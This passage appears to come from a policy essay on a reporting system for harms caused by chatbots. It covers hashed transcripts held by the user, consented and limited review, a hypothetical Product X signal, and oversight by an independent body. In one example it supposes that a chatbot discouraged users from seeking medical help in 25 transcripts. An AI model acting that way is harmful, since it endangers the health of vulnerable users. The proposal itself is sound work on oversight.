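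The system should store contact details separately from the rest of the form, and give each reporter a case number and a secret code for correcting or withdrawing their report. Before the first question, the form should warn that nobody reads reports immediately and show where to get urgent help.

The transcript would stay closed unless someone needed it:

1. The user downloads the account export, calculates its hash and enters the hash on the form. The hash later shows whether the file has changed since then.
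2. The user keeps the file or gives an encrypted copy to a trusted holder, such as a hospital or university library. If the user is too ill, a relative can ask the company to preserve the account without asking to read it.
3. Staff analyse the forms alone. They ask for a transcript only after a death or another very serious event, or when a signal needs checking.
4. The request states which question the reviewer wants to answer and which passages are needed. The user, or someone with legal authority to act for them, agrees or refuses.
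5. A trained reviewer reads those passages on the holder's computer, records the answers in codes and leaves without a copy.

For the invented signal about Product X, reviewers would ask for only 40 of the 2,200 transcripts. They would first compare the dates of the reports with the dates of the harm. If 32 of the 40 reports arrived in the fortnight after a newspaper story but described harm from the previous two years, publicity would probably explain the PRR of 4. The transcripts could still show a fault that the company should fix. For example, if the chatbot had discouraged users from seeking medical help in 25 of them, its developers could test for that behaviour immediately.

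Under this arrangement, some users will lose their files, delete them in shame or refuse to share them. Reviewers should publish how many people they asked and how many refused. A malicious reporter could also invent a case and claim that the transcript is lost. Staff could ask a small random sample of reporters for proof that their chatbot account exists, without asking for its contents, and mark cases they can't verify.

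An independent public body should run the system, since companies have an interest in how it classifies their products. Companies would have to forward complaints that meet the four minimum requirements, preserve the accounts involved, and identify the model version from the dates. They should also report each month how many people used each version and for how many hours. Analysts could then compare the number of reports with the amount of use, instead of relying only on one product's share of complaints.
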